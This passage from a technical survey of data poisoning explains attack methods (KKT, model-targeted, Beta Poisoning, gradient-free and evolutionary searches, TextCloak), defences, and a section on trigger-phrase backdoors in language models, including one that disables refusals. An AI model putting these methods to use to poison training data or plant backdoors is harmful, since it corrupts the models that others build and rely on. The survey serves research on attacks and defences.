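| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds to reach 17% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes to reach 23% |

The influence attack took over 600 times as long as the KKT attack, even though it was the only one to use a graphics processor. It was also too slow for the IMDB reviews, which have almost 90,000 features. The two attacks with decoys did more damage even though they solve a substitute problem, most likely because the influence attack got stuck at a poor local optimum. They also lost less effectiveness when the attacker had to use the training data instead of the test set.

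The decoys did not have to be reachable, since aiming for a very bad model and missing it sometimes did more damage than reaching a less bad one. The KKT attack's main limitation is that it scales poorly with the number of classes. With ten classes, an attack may need 90 distinct points, and trying every way of dividing the budget among them becomes impossible. The min-max attack avoids this search by choosing the classes itself. With 3% poison, it raised the error on all ten MNIST digits from 7.5% to at least 13.7% under the two filters tested.

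### How much poison a target model needs

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, choose the poisoning points one at a time. They train a model on the current data, find the point where its loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, add that point to the data and retrain. The attacker can stop whenever the model is close enough to the target, so the attacker doesn't have to fix the number of points in advance.

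In the toy model that averages 1, 2, 2, 3 and any added numbers from 0 to 10, suppose the target is an average of 4. The clean average is 2, and the loss (θ − x)² at θ = 2 exceeds the loss at θ = 4 by the most when x = 10. Adding 10 raises the average to 3.6. Comparing the losses at 3.6 and 4 gives 10 again, and adding it raises the average to about 4.67, which is above the target. The loss at 4.67 exceeds the loss at 4 by the most when x = 0, and adding 0 brings the average to exactly 4.

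Suya and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with suitable regularisation, the trained model approaches any target model that training can produce. After T added points, the largest remaining difference in loss between the two is at most on the order of log(T)/T. This bound is higher for targets that fit the clean data badly, since the poison has to outweigh more of the clean data.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of points that any attack needs to reach a given target. If the target is 4, training reaches it only when no other model has a lower total loss. On the clean data, 4 has a loss of 18 and 3.9 has a loss of 16.44, so the poison's loss must be at least 1.56 lower at 4 than at 3.9. A single point can contribute at most 1.21 of that difference, which happens at x = 10. The attacker therefore needs at least 1.56/1.21 = 1.29 points, which means two. Two points at 8 do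 give an average of 4, so the bound is exact here and the three-point attack used one more point than necessary.

In Suya and colleagues' experiments, this attack came closer to every target than the KKT attack did with the same number of points. It did more damage than the KKT attack when the goal was to raise the error on a chosen group of people or inputs, and about the same when the goal was to lower overall accuracy. It has to retrain the model after adding each point, but adding two copies of a point at a time halved the running time on a digit task and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%. The guarantees cover only how the attack approaches a given target, because Suya and colleagues took their targets from Koh and colleagues' heuristic.

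Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, express the threshold in terms of gradients. At θ = 4, the clean data in the toy example pull the model down with a total gradient of 16, and one poison point can pull it up with at most 12. The attacker therefore needs at least 1.33 poison points for every four clean ones, or 33% of the number of clean points. With 400 clean points of the same kind, the attacker would need 134. If the poison values had no upper limit, one point could supply whatever gradient was needed, and there would be no threshold. The same is true of least-squares regression with unbounded data.

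Logistic regression has a threshold even if the attacker can use any features at all. Take a target model with parameters w, and let t be its score on a poison point, positive if the model agrees with the point's label. The product of w with the point's gradient is

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

This product is never lower than about −0.28, which it reaches near t = 1.28. Points with a higher score have almost no loss, so they hardly pull on the model, and points with a negative score pull it in the wrong direction. If c is the average of the same product over the clean data, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 times as much poison as clean data. For c = 0.05 this is 18%, so an attack with a 3% budget cannot produce the target model, whatever data it uses. The attacker might still produce a different model that does as much harm, so the threshold for one target does not limit the overall damage.

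Lu and colleagues investigated why poisoning attacks had done so little damage to neural networks. When they directly changed the weights of a convolutional network by half their overall size, its accuracy on MNIST fell by 24.8 points. Their earlier attack, TGDA, had used poisoned data to change the weights by 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Much less accurate models therefore exist near the original one, which leaves the question of whether training on poisoned data can produce them.

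Lu and colleagues' attack, Gradient Cancelling, refines the KKT attack. Its target is a network whose weights have been corrupted directly, and it adjusts the poison by gradient descent until the total gradient at those weights is close to zero. They report that it significantly improved on earlier indiscriminate attacks. However, the hypergradient attack of 2025 did far more damage when every pixel had to have a valid value.

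For a neural network, a zero gradient at the target weights is a weaker condition than for a convex model. It ensures only that training would stay at those weights if it started there. A victim who starts from random weights may end up with different ones, and the attack's objective doesn't account for the path training takes.

### A shortcut for linear classifiers

In 2021, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues asked in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation to poison linear classifiers. Their heuristic, Beta Poisoning, places points labelled as one class where the other class is densest, so that no straight boundary can separate the two. The attacker needs only a separate sample of similar data, not the victim's model or training set.

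The attack estimates the density of the class by adding up bell-shaped curves, one centred on each sample. It builds each poison point as a weighted sum of a few real images and adjusts only the weights. About 15 images are enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, so the attacker optimises 15 or 30 numbers per point instead of 784 or 3,072 pixel values.

Cinà and colleagues used pairs of classes to compare it with gradient-based bilevel attacks. The training sets had 400 digits or 300 photographs, and poison made up 20% of the final data. The table gives average running times for one pair from each dataset. In their notation, a higher C means weaker regularisation.

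| Victim and data | Bilevel attack, C = 1 | Bilevel attack, C = 100 | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 149 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine, frogs and ships | 116 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 16,851 seconds | 6,386 seconds | 9 seconds |

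The heuristic lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. This is surprising because the heuristic doesn't put its points where the bilevel objective is highest. In a two-dimensional illustration, the objective was highest when a single point was far from both classes, but the heuristic put the point in the middle of one class.

The comparison shows that the heuristic can match two particular gradient attacks, but not that it is close to the best possible attack, since the gradient attacks may themselves have stopped at poor local optima. The 20% budget is also large, and the victims used no filter.

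A filter would probably have helped. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that the poisoned points lie close together near the centre of the wrong class, and designed four defences around this:

- One removes points that are unusually close to their neighbours.
- One removes points whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label from a wider circle of neighbours.
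- One groups the points of a class by their distance from the other class's centre and removes the closest group.
- One removes every point within a set distance of the other class's centre.

The filters based on closeness to neighbours and on a fixed distance found all the poison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without removing any clean data. The grouping method did the same on MNIST and came close on CIFAR-10. Comparing labels found almost all the poison, but 38% to 45% of the points it removed were clean.

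The perfect scores depend on thresholds that Gulciftci and Gursoy chose for the best accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. A real defender doesn't know this, and the scores fell when the thresholds were too low or too high. Gulciftci and Gursoy also leave attacks designed to evade the defences to future work. The first defence removes crowded points, whereas the neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues tested removes isolated ones. Poison made of copies of two points would pass the neighbour filter and probably fail the first defence, so an attacker facing both would have to spread the poison out enough to avoid crowding without leaving points isolated.

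### Backdoors without optimisation

The largest poisoning experiment on language models did not optimise the poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents, made by a fixed recipe and meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination of settings.

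At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

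In a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success of a backdoor that switches the output from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

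This seems to conflict with the thresholds above, which are shares of the clean data and so require more poison points as the dataset grows. The difference probably comes from the attack's goal. In the toy example, every clean point pulls the average back towards 2. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to counteract the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, so clean data does have some effect.

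An attacker who can write the desired behaviour straight into the training data may therefore not need optimisation. The secret sequences in *Winter Soldier*, and the mislabelled photograph that gradient matching is meant to imitate, could also have been added directly. Optimisation becomes useful when the attacker can't add such examples because the labels must be correct or a filter would catch them. It is also useful when the goal is to make the model worse at something it learns from the clean data.

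The 250-document result also doesn't show how strong an optimised attack on a language model would be. It puts an upper limit on how much poison this backdoor needs, and an optimised attack might need fewer than 100 documents. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Optimised poison might make a backdoor more complex or more durable, but experiments with a fixed recipe cannot measure by how much.

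## Search without gradients

Gradient matching and the decoy attacks avoid the victim's training, but the attacker still has to differentiate the loss of some model, which is sometimes impossible. A company may train on the data it receives and return only predictions, so the attacker sees neither the model nor its loss. A clustering algorithm, which sorts unlabelled points into groups, has no useful derivative, because moving one point slightly usually leaves every group unchanged and occasionally changes the groups abruptly. Poison made of words, links or categories can change only in discrete steps. The earlier attacks on graphs and text treated such choices as continuous when computing gradients, but the real poison may do less damage than the calculation predicts.

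The alternative is to compare finished results. The attacker picks a poison p, has a model trained on it, and records the score

h(p) = F(p, θ∗(p)).

Each query, meaning each value of h, is a full training run.

Many query-based methods come from attacks on test inputs, which alter the inputs to a trained model rather than its training data, so each query is a single prediction. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, write that such attacks typically allow 10,000 or 100,000 queries. A poisoner can use the same methods, but not with that many queries, because each one requires training a model. If training a small image classifier took ten minutes, 10,000 queries would take 69 days and 100,000 would take nearly two years.

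### Estimating a gradient from scores

A zeroth-order method estimates a gradient from function values alone. The most direct version changes one number in the poison slightly, retrains the model, and divides the change in the score by the change in the number, then repeats this for every other number. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one gradient would take about 3.1 million training runs.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, change all the numbers at once in random directions. Write d for the number of variables and u₁, …, u_q for q random directions, each a vector of length 1. With a small step μ, the estimate is

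(d/q) Σ [h(p + μuᵢ) − h(p)]/μ · uᵢ.

The fraction is the slope of the score in the direction uᵢ, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives a vector. The factor d is needed because a random direction recovers, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. Each estimate takes q + 1 training runs.

Suppose the poison consists of two numbers and the true gradient is (2, 1). In the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 2, which gives an estimate of (2.4, 3.2). In the direction (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 1, which gives (1.6, −1.2). Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly (2, 1). The average is exact only because the two directions are perpendicular, which random directions rarely are.

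If the step is small enough for the score to be nearly linear, the expected squared error is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound that also grows with d/q and includes a term for the error from scoring on a random batch of data. The table shows what the ratio means in practice.

| Variables in the poison | Typical error with 10 directions, relative to the gradient's length | Directions needed for an error of 10% |
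|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1 million |
| 3,072,000 | 554 | 307 million |

Changing one variable at a time would give an accurate gradient with far fewer runs than random directions need, but random directions let the attacker take a step after only a handful of runs. The errors of successive estimates partly cancel, so many small steps can still raise the score, but the number of steps grows with d.

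A larger step μ can help, because the method then in effect follows a smoothed version of the score. In the earlier example of a rippled score, p + 0.01 sin(1000p), the exact gradient often points the wrong way. With μ = 0.1, the estimated slope stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the attacker always moves in the right direction.

Randomness in training is harder to deal with. If the scores of two runs on the same poison differ by 0.01 because of their seeds, dividing by μ = 0.1 produces an error of 0.1 in the slope, which the formula multiplies by d. Liu and colleagues use the same random batch for both scores in each difference, so some of the noise cancels. A poisoner could fix the seed for the same reason.

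### A test on logistic regression

Liu and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 artificial examples with 100 features each, using 70% of them for training. The attacker added the same 100 numbers, each between −2 and 2, to 15% of the training examples. This cut the accuracy of a logistic regression from 94% to below 70%. An attack with exact gradients did about as well, and around five random directions per estimate were enough to nearly match it.

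However, this attack alternates between one step on the poison and one step on the victim's parameters, estimating both gradients from values of the loss, so it does not train a model for every query. By the formula, its 50,000 rounds need about 600,000 loss values, each on a batch of 100 examples. A computer can produce these quickly, whereas 600,000 ten-minute training runs would take more than 11 years. The attacker also needs access to the loss at any parameters, which a company that returns only predictions would not provide.

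The problem is also easier than most poisoning problems because the attacker maximises the same loss that training minimises, so F and L are the same function. At the trained parameters ∂L/∂θ is zero, so ∂F/∂θ is zero too, and only the direct effect ∂F/∂p remains in the hypergradient. When the attacker scores the model on clean data instead, only the indirect effect remains, and it depends on dθ∗/dp. A min-max problem avoids computing this derivative, which is the main difficulty of poisoning. As with the min-max attack of Koh and colleagues, a high training loss need not mean real damage. The fall in test accuracy shows that the damage here was real, but the result is weak evidence that zeroth-order methods would work on a true bilevel problem.

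### Bayesian optimisation

The random-direction method uses each score for one step and then discards it. Bayesian optimisation keeps all the scores and fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process. For any poison the attacker hasn't tried, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score and a standard deviation. It assumes that similar poisons have similar scores, and a function called the kernel sets how quickly the scores become unrelated as the poisons get further apart. The standard deviation is therefore small near poisons the attacker has already tried and large elsewhere.

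An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a value for trying each candidate. Shukla and colleagues use the expected improvement,

EI(p) = E[max(h(p) − h_best, 0)],

where h_best is the highest score so far. Suppose the best poison so far lowers accuracy by 10 points. One candidate has a predicted score of 11 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 5. Their expected improvements are 1.08 and 1.53, so the attacker tries the second candidate. It will probably do worse than the current best, but it has a fair chance of doing much better.

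The search then runs in a loop:

1. The attacker trains on a few random poisons and records their scores.
2. The attacker fits the Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
3. The attacker looks for the poison with the highest expected improvement, which requires no training.
4. The attacker trains on that poison, adds its score to the record and returns to step 2.

This should suit poisoning, where each query requires a whole training run, so choosing queries carefully is worth the extra work. The obstacle is the number of variables. If each variable can be either high or low, 20 variables have about a million combinations and 40 have about a trillion, so a few hundred scores provide little information about most of them. Finding the query with the highest expected improvement also becomes a hard optimisation problem. A few dozen variables is a cautious limit. Franceschi and colleagues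 give a limit of a few hundred, and much depends on how smoothly the score varies.

To attack test images, Shukla and colleagues got around the limit by searching for a coarse pattern of 48 to 972 numbers and enlarging it to the size of the image, which has about 150,000. With fewer than 200 queries per image, they succeeded about as often as existing attacks or more often. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, saved further queries by starting the Gaussian process from the loss of a surrogate model, so queries are needed only to correct the surrogate's errors. They also attacked test inputs. A poisoner could start from an estimate of the damage that takes little compute, such as the loss after a few unrolled training steps, but this is only a suggestion.

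The search space has to shrink much more for poisoning, because even with 48 numbers per image, 1,000 poisoned images have 48,000 variables. Adding the same pattern to every image would reduce this to 48, but the attacker would lose most of the freedom that makes optimised poison effective.

Liu and colleagues compared their zeroth-order method on the logistic regression task with STABLEOPT, a Bayesian method for min-max problems. The zeroth-order method reached a much lower test accuracy within 500 seconds, and STABLEOPT scaled worse. This is unsurprising with 100 variables, but the comparison also put STABLEOPT at a disadvantage because it measured running time when queries took almost no time, so fitting and searching the Gaussian process counted heavily against it. This would matter far less if every query took ten minutes of training. Running time may not fully explain the result, though,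 because the zeroth-order method also came closer to the optimum on a toy problem with two variables, where both methods used the same number of queries per round.

Bayesian optimisation has had some success in attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning*, use the method to choose the weights of a few neurons in a malicious participant's copy, and report that this halved the shared model's confidence in its predictions. The attacker sets the parameters directly and doesn't have to find data that would produce them, so the experiment offers little guidance on data poisoning, where testing each candidate requires a training run.

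### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary or genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate poisons. Selection picks parents, favouring those that score well. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, and mutation changes some of its entries at random. The algorithm scores the new candidate, may drop weaker ones, and repeats. It works as well with links or words as with pixels, because mutation can add a link or replace a word without a derivative.

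Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, applied this to clustering. Their attacker sees the data, may alter some of the points within a limit, and can run the clustering algorithm but knows nothing about how it works. The inner problem is the clustering itself, so each query means clustering the whole dataset again. The attacker minimises

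similarity of the groups before and after + λ × (number of altered entries) × (largest alteration).

A standard genetic algorithm with a population of 100 might need 100 queries per generation. Cinà and colleagues start with one candidate and add one per generation, so each generation needs only one query. They choose a parent with probability proportional to e⁻ˢ, where s is the value of the objective and lower is better. If two candidates have values of 0.5 and 0.9, the first has a 60% chance of being chosen, so weaker candidates still contribute often. Mutation adds random noise to some entries and resets others to zero, which keeps the number of alterations low.

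The search converges slowly because it tries only one new candidate per generation. Cinà and colleagues therefore guide it by making every alteration push a point towards the centre of the target cluster. They report that the attack matched or outperformed an earlier gradient-free attack, and that the altered data also misled supervised classifiers. They also prove that the algorithm converges, but its total computation is still one clustering run per generation.

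*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, published in January 2026) makes each query faster. It attacks clustering algorithms that look for dense regions, whose slowest step is comparing points with one another. Most of these comparisons involve only clean points, so the attacker's changes don't affect them. Sonic therefore processes the clean data once and saves the result. For each candidate, it starts from the saved state and adds only the poisoned points, using an incremental clustering algorithm that approximates the victim's.

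The table shows how much faster Sonic was than the same kind of attack with full re-clustering. Each dataset had 4,000 images from two classes, and for CIFAR-10 the attack altered features from a pretrained network instead of pixels.

| Dataset | 1% of the points poisoned | 10% of the points poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27 times faster | 8 to 10 times faster |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 times faster | 22 times faster |

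The advantage shrinks as the budget grows because Sonic has to add every poisoned point again for each candidate. On artificial data with fewer than about 500 points or 200 features, it was no faster than full re-clustering. Sonic did about as much damage as the slower attack throughout. But unlike the attack of Cinà and colleagues, it assumes that the attacker knows the victim's algorithm. It also requires an incremental algorithm that behaves similarly to the victim's.

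Sonic converged within about 110 generations, which is surprisingly few. Poisoning 1% of 4,000 MNIST images involves 31,360 pixel values, far too many to optimise with 110 blind guesses. The search was likely this quick because mutation moves points towards their nearest neighbours in the clusters under attack, which tends to merge the clusters. This rule partly substitutes for a gradient, but an attacker who wants to damage a neural network has no equally simple rule.

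Neural networks have no exact counterpart to Sonic's saved state either, because each example affects every later training step. Restarting from weights trained on clean data comes closest, but doing so weakened the TGDA attack.

On graphs, gradients can guide the search. *SOPA* (2025) attacks models that learn to describe the nodes of a graph without labels. It combines an evolutionary search with gradients and concentrates on the nodes and links to which the model is most sensitive. Some guidance of this kind is essential, because testing every possible change of a single link would take one training run per pair of nodes, and the citation graph Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs.

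The attack reduced node classification accuracy by an average of 3% more than existing methods when it changed only links, and by 4.5% more when it also changed node attributes. These figures are for gradients and queries combined, so they do not show how much the evolutionary search contributed.

### Rewriting text by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning can search for poison made of fluent text. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, use it to protect text from unauthorised fine-tuning. The owner rewrites the text before publishing it so that people can still use it, but a language model fine-tuned on it performs badly. This is technically an indiscriminate poisoning attack, although the poisoner owns the data and the victim is whoever takes it.

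A language model, Llama-3-8B, does the rewriting. It changes only the questions or instructions and leaves the answers as they were. Training it works as follows:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a small batch of examples.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate model takes one fine-tuning step on it.
3. The reward is the surrogate's loss on a few clean validation examples, minus penalties if the rewritten text drifts too far from the original meaning or reads unnaturally.
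4. The rewriting model becomes more likely to produce versions that earned above-average rewards, and less likely to produce the others.

The size of each adjustment depends on the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the results are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, so the largest adjustment is towards the last version. The update differentiates only the rewriting model's own probabilities, which are always available, so it never has to differentiate through the surrogate's fine-tuning.

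The inner problem here is even shorter than MetaPoison's, which unrolls two steps. This keeps the amount of computation down. Training the rewriting model took between 1.4 and 19.6 hours on a single graphics processor, and the trained model then rewrote each training set in less than ten minutes. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which was also the surrogate.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the original text | Fine-tuned on the protected text |
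|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| RACE (reading) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 51.7% |

The average drop of 17.7 points comes mostly from ARC-Challenge and MedQA, where fine-tuning on the protected text left the model much worse than no fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, RACE and MATH, fine-tuning on the protected text still improved the model, so someone who took the text would have gained from it. Methods that insert or replace individual words lowered the average by less than 3 points.

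To measure how much the search contributed, Zhao and colleagues also had the untrained rewriting model paraphrase the text. The search made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, where the surrogate scored 81.8% after fine-tuning on the plain paraphrases and 42.7% after fine-tuning on the optimised text. On MATH, the search had little effect. The scores were 36.3% and 34.5%, a gap not much larger than the variation between random seeds.

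The protected text also kept most of its effect when mixed with clean data. When only 20% of 1,000 ARC-Challenge examples were protected, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2%. This suggests that the protected examples teach the model something harmful, because if they were merely useless, the model could still have learned from the other 80%.

### Shortcuts from hyperparameter tuning

Engineers who tune hyperparameters also face queries that take a lot of computation, and they often reduce the total by stopping poor candidates early. The best-known method is successive halving. Suppose a poisoner has 32 candidates and a full training run takes 160 epochs. A full run on every candidate would take 5,120 epochs. With successive halving, the poisoner trains a model on each candidate for 5 epochs, keeps the best 16 and continues to 10 epochs, keeps the best 8 and continues to 20, and so on until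 one model reaches 160. This takes 560 epochs, or three and a half full runs.

The method works only if early scores predict final ones, and it is doubtful that they do for poison. In the toy example, the model θ is the average of 1, 2, 2, 3 and p, and the attacker wants θ far from 2. Suppose training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Poison | Score after 2 steps | Score after 3 steps | Final score |
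|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| p = 10 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 2.56 |

An attacker who drops the weaker candidate after two steps loses the poison that would have done 16 times as much damage. Hyperband, a later method, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times. Some runs start with many candidates and stop most of them early, while others start with a few and train them for longer. None of the query-based attacks described above stops candidates partway through training this way, so early stopping seems to remain a proposal for poisoning.

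Poisoners already use proxy models that take less computation, including Sonic's incremental clustering and the surrogate in *TextCloak*. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also replaces the attacker's score with a proxy. Its victim runs 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft blobs called Gaussians. The attacker alters the photographs to make training use as much time and memory as possible. The attacker can't differentiate time and memory use, or the step in which the algorithm adds or removes blobs. But sharper images lead to more blobs, which take more computation, so the attacker maximises sharpness, which does have a gradient.

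The attack still needs a model of the scene. Sharpening each photograph separately was much less effective, because the altered photographs were no longer consistent views of the same objects. The attacker therefore trains a proxy scene, sharpens one view of it at a time, and updates the proxy by one step after each view. With a good enough substitute for the score, the attacker can use gradients again and no longer needs a training run for every candidate.

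A poisoner could also write a program that generates poison and search over the program's settings, rather than over the poison itself. The shift that Liu and colleagues add to all their poisoned examples is a simple case with 100 settings, while the rewriting model in *TextCloak* has far more. A generator with a dozen settings would be small enough for Bayesian optimisation, and 200 training runs of ten minutes would take about 33 hours. Using Bayesian optimisation with such a generator is also still a proposal for data poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues' statistical attack succeeds while following a few fixed rules, which gives some reason to think the method could work on simple models. But the search can find only the best poison the generator can produce, which may be much weaker than the best poison within the budget.

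## When the victim trains differently from the attacker's model

An attacker can compute poison only against the training they expect. The victim may use a different architecture, random seed, data order or regularisation strength, which changes the inner problem. The attacker can average over seeds and data orders, but choices the victim makes after receiving the poison are harder to allow for because they depend on the poison.

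### A victim who retunes

The strength of regularisation is such a choice. In the toy model, θ is the average of 1, 2, 2, 3 and one poison point p between 0 and 10, and the attacker wants θ far from a validation value of 2. Suppose the victim adds a penalty λθ² to the sum of squared distances. Training then gives

θ = (8 + p)/(5 + λ).

On clean data the best λ is zero, since the average is already 2. If the victim keeps λ = 0, the best poison is p = 10, which moves θ to 3.6 and gives F = 2.56. But a victim who retunes λ after the poison is added picks λ = 4, which returns θ to 2. The victim can cancel any p above 2 this way. An attacker who expects this chooses p = 0, because a penalty only shrinks θ and can't correct a value that is too low. The damage is then 0.16, so a test that keeps λ at its clean value overstates the damage by a factor of 16.

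In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues objected that Biggio and colleagues, Mei and Zhu, and others had kept the hyperparameters constant however much poison they added. Huang Xiao and colleagues had done the same in a 2015 study, which found that linear classifiers were very vulnerable even with regularisation.

To model a victim who retunes, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues put two objectives in the outer problem. Write λ for the victim's hyperparameters and V for the loss on the victim's validation data. Then

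the victim chooses λ to minimise V(θ∗(p, λ)),

the attacker chooses p to maximise F(θ∗(p, λ)),

where θ∗(p, λ) is the θ that minimises L(p, λ, θ).

This is a multiobjective bilevel problem. The victim controls the validation data, a small set of trusted examples that the attacker cannot change. In the worst case, the attacker knows these examples and uses them to measure how well the poison works. F and V are then the same function, which the attacker maximises and the victim minimises.

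The victim needs the trusted set for this to work. Ordinary cross-validation uses each part of the training data in turn for validation, so a victim who relied on it would tune λ partly to fit the poison.

The damage also depends on whether the victim chooses λ before or after seeing the poison. In the toy example, a victim who must choose first does best with λ = 1.5, which limits the damage to 0.59, compared with 0.16 for a victim who tunes afterwards. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the problem with the victim choosing first, but their algorithm updates both sides together and searches for a point where neither attacker nor victim gains from a small change. In the toy example, p = 0 with λ = 0 is such a point.

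The algorithm uses reverse-mode differentiation, so a single backward pass gives the hypergradients for both the poison and λ. Including λ adds little computation, because with a penalty of (e^λ/2)‖θ‖² and learning rate η, the partial derivative of a training step with respect to λ is −ηe^λθ, which equals the penalty's contribution to that step.

### What happened to the attacks

The 2020 experiments used 512 training images, of which up to 85 (16.6%) were poisoned. In one experiment, a network with 266,433 parameters learned to tell dogs from fish. With a weak, fixed penalty, its test error rose to as much as 12%. When the penalty was retuned under attack, the error rose moderately and levelled off once 10% of the data was poisoned.

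*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), a later and larger study, used 5,000 training images per task. The attacker could replace up to 1,750 of them (35%) and optimised the poison in batches of 350 images. A CIFAR-10 batch contains more than a million pixel values.

| Task | Trusted validation images | Training steps, logistic regression | Network parameters | Training steps, network |
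|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 500 | 140 | 25,393 | 700 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers or pullovers | 500 | 160 | 25,393 | 800 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes or frogs | 1,000 | 500 | 198,785 | 800 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the L2 penalty, the squared-norm penalty used in ridge regression. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The second row of the table applies only to logistic regression, because cross-validation took too much computation for the networks.

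| How the victim sets the penalty | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Large fixed value | Less accurate, especially on CIFAR-10 | Error rises moderately |
| Tuned on trusted data with the poison present | About as accurate as with no penalty, or better | Error rises moderately |

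The tuned penalty grew with the share of poison and then levelled off, so it compensated for the attack only up to a point. A larger penalty helps because it adds to the Hessian in the implicit formula, and a larger Hessian means that the trained parameters move less when the poison changes. Clean data often need little regularisation, so the earlier tests, which kept the clean setting, examined the model when it was most sensitive to poison and underestimated how much regularisation can help. L1 regularisation, the kind used in LASSO, helped about as much.

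The networks benefited more than logistic regression, presumably because an attacker can change a network's decision boundary more freely. In some runs each layer had its own penalty, which gave almost the same error as a single penalty. The penalties on the later layers grew faster at first, which suggests that the attack mainly changes those layers. On two of the three tasks, though, the first layer's penalty also rose quickly once more than 20% of the data was poison.

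Poison also changed which features logistic regression relied on. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues took the k features with the largest weights before and after the attack, and measured the overlap with an index that is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for a random choice. With r features in common out of d, the index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

If 20 of the top 40 pixels in an MNIST image stay the same, the index is 0.47. The index fell as the share of poisoned data grew, because the poisoned model gave more weight to less relevant pixels. Regularisation slowed the fall.

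These results depend heavily on the trusted data. A victim with 500 clean images could also use them to find and remove poison, as in the reweighting experiments of Franceschi and colleagues. More trusted data can also hurt the victim, since the attacker is assumed to know it and can use it to compute poison that overfits less. With a smaller trusted set, the tuned models had lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher error on CIFAR-10.

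Retuning may also look more protective than it is, because the attacker's problem becomes harder when λ moves too, and gradient methods may then find poison that is further from the best possible. Koh and colleagues, whose attacks pass data sanitisation, found that stronger regularisation can sometimes make outlier filters less effective. Even so, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) seems right to recommend that organisations training on untrusted data readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

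### Stealth as part of the objective

A victim who notices the poison may discard the whole training set, which is an even larger change to the inner problem. In January 2026 the same researchers addressed this in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Their attacker maximises

αF − (1 − α)R,

where F is the validation error, R is the risk of detection, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage.

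To define R, they fit a regression to the clean data and compute σ, the typical distance of clean points from the fitted line. They then shift the line up by σ and down by σ, compute the poison's loss relative to each shifted line, and multiply the two losses. For a single poison point at distance r from the original line, this gives

R = (r² − σ²)²/4.

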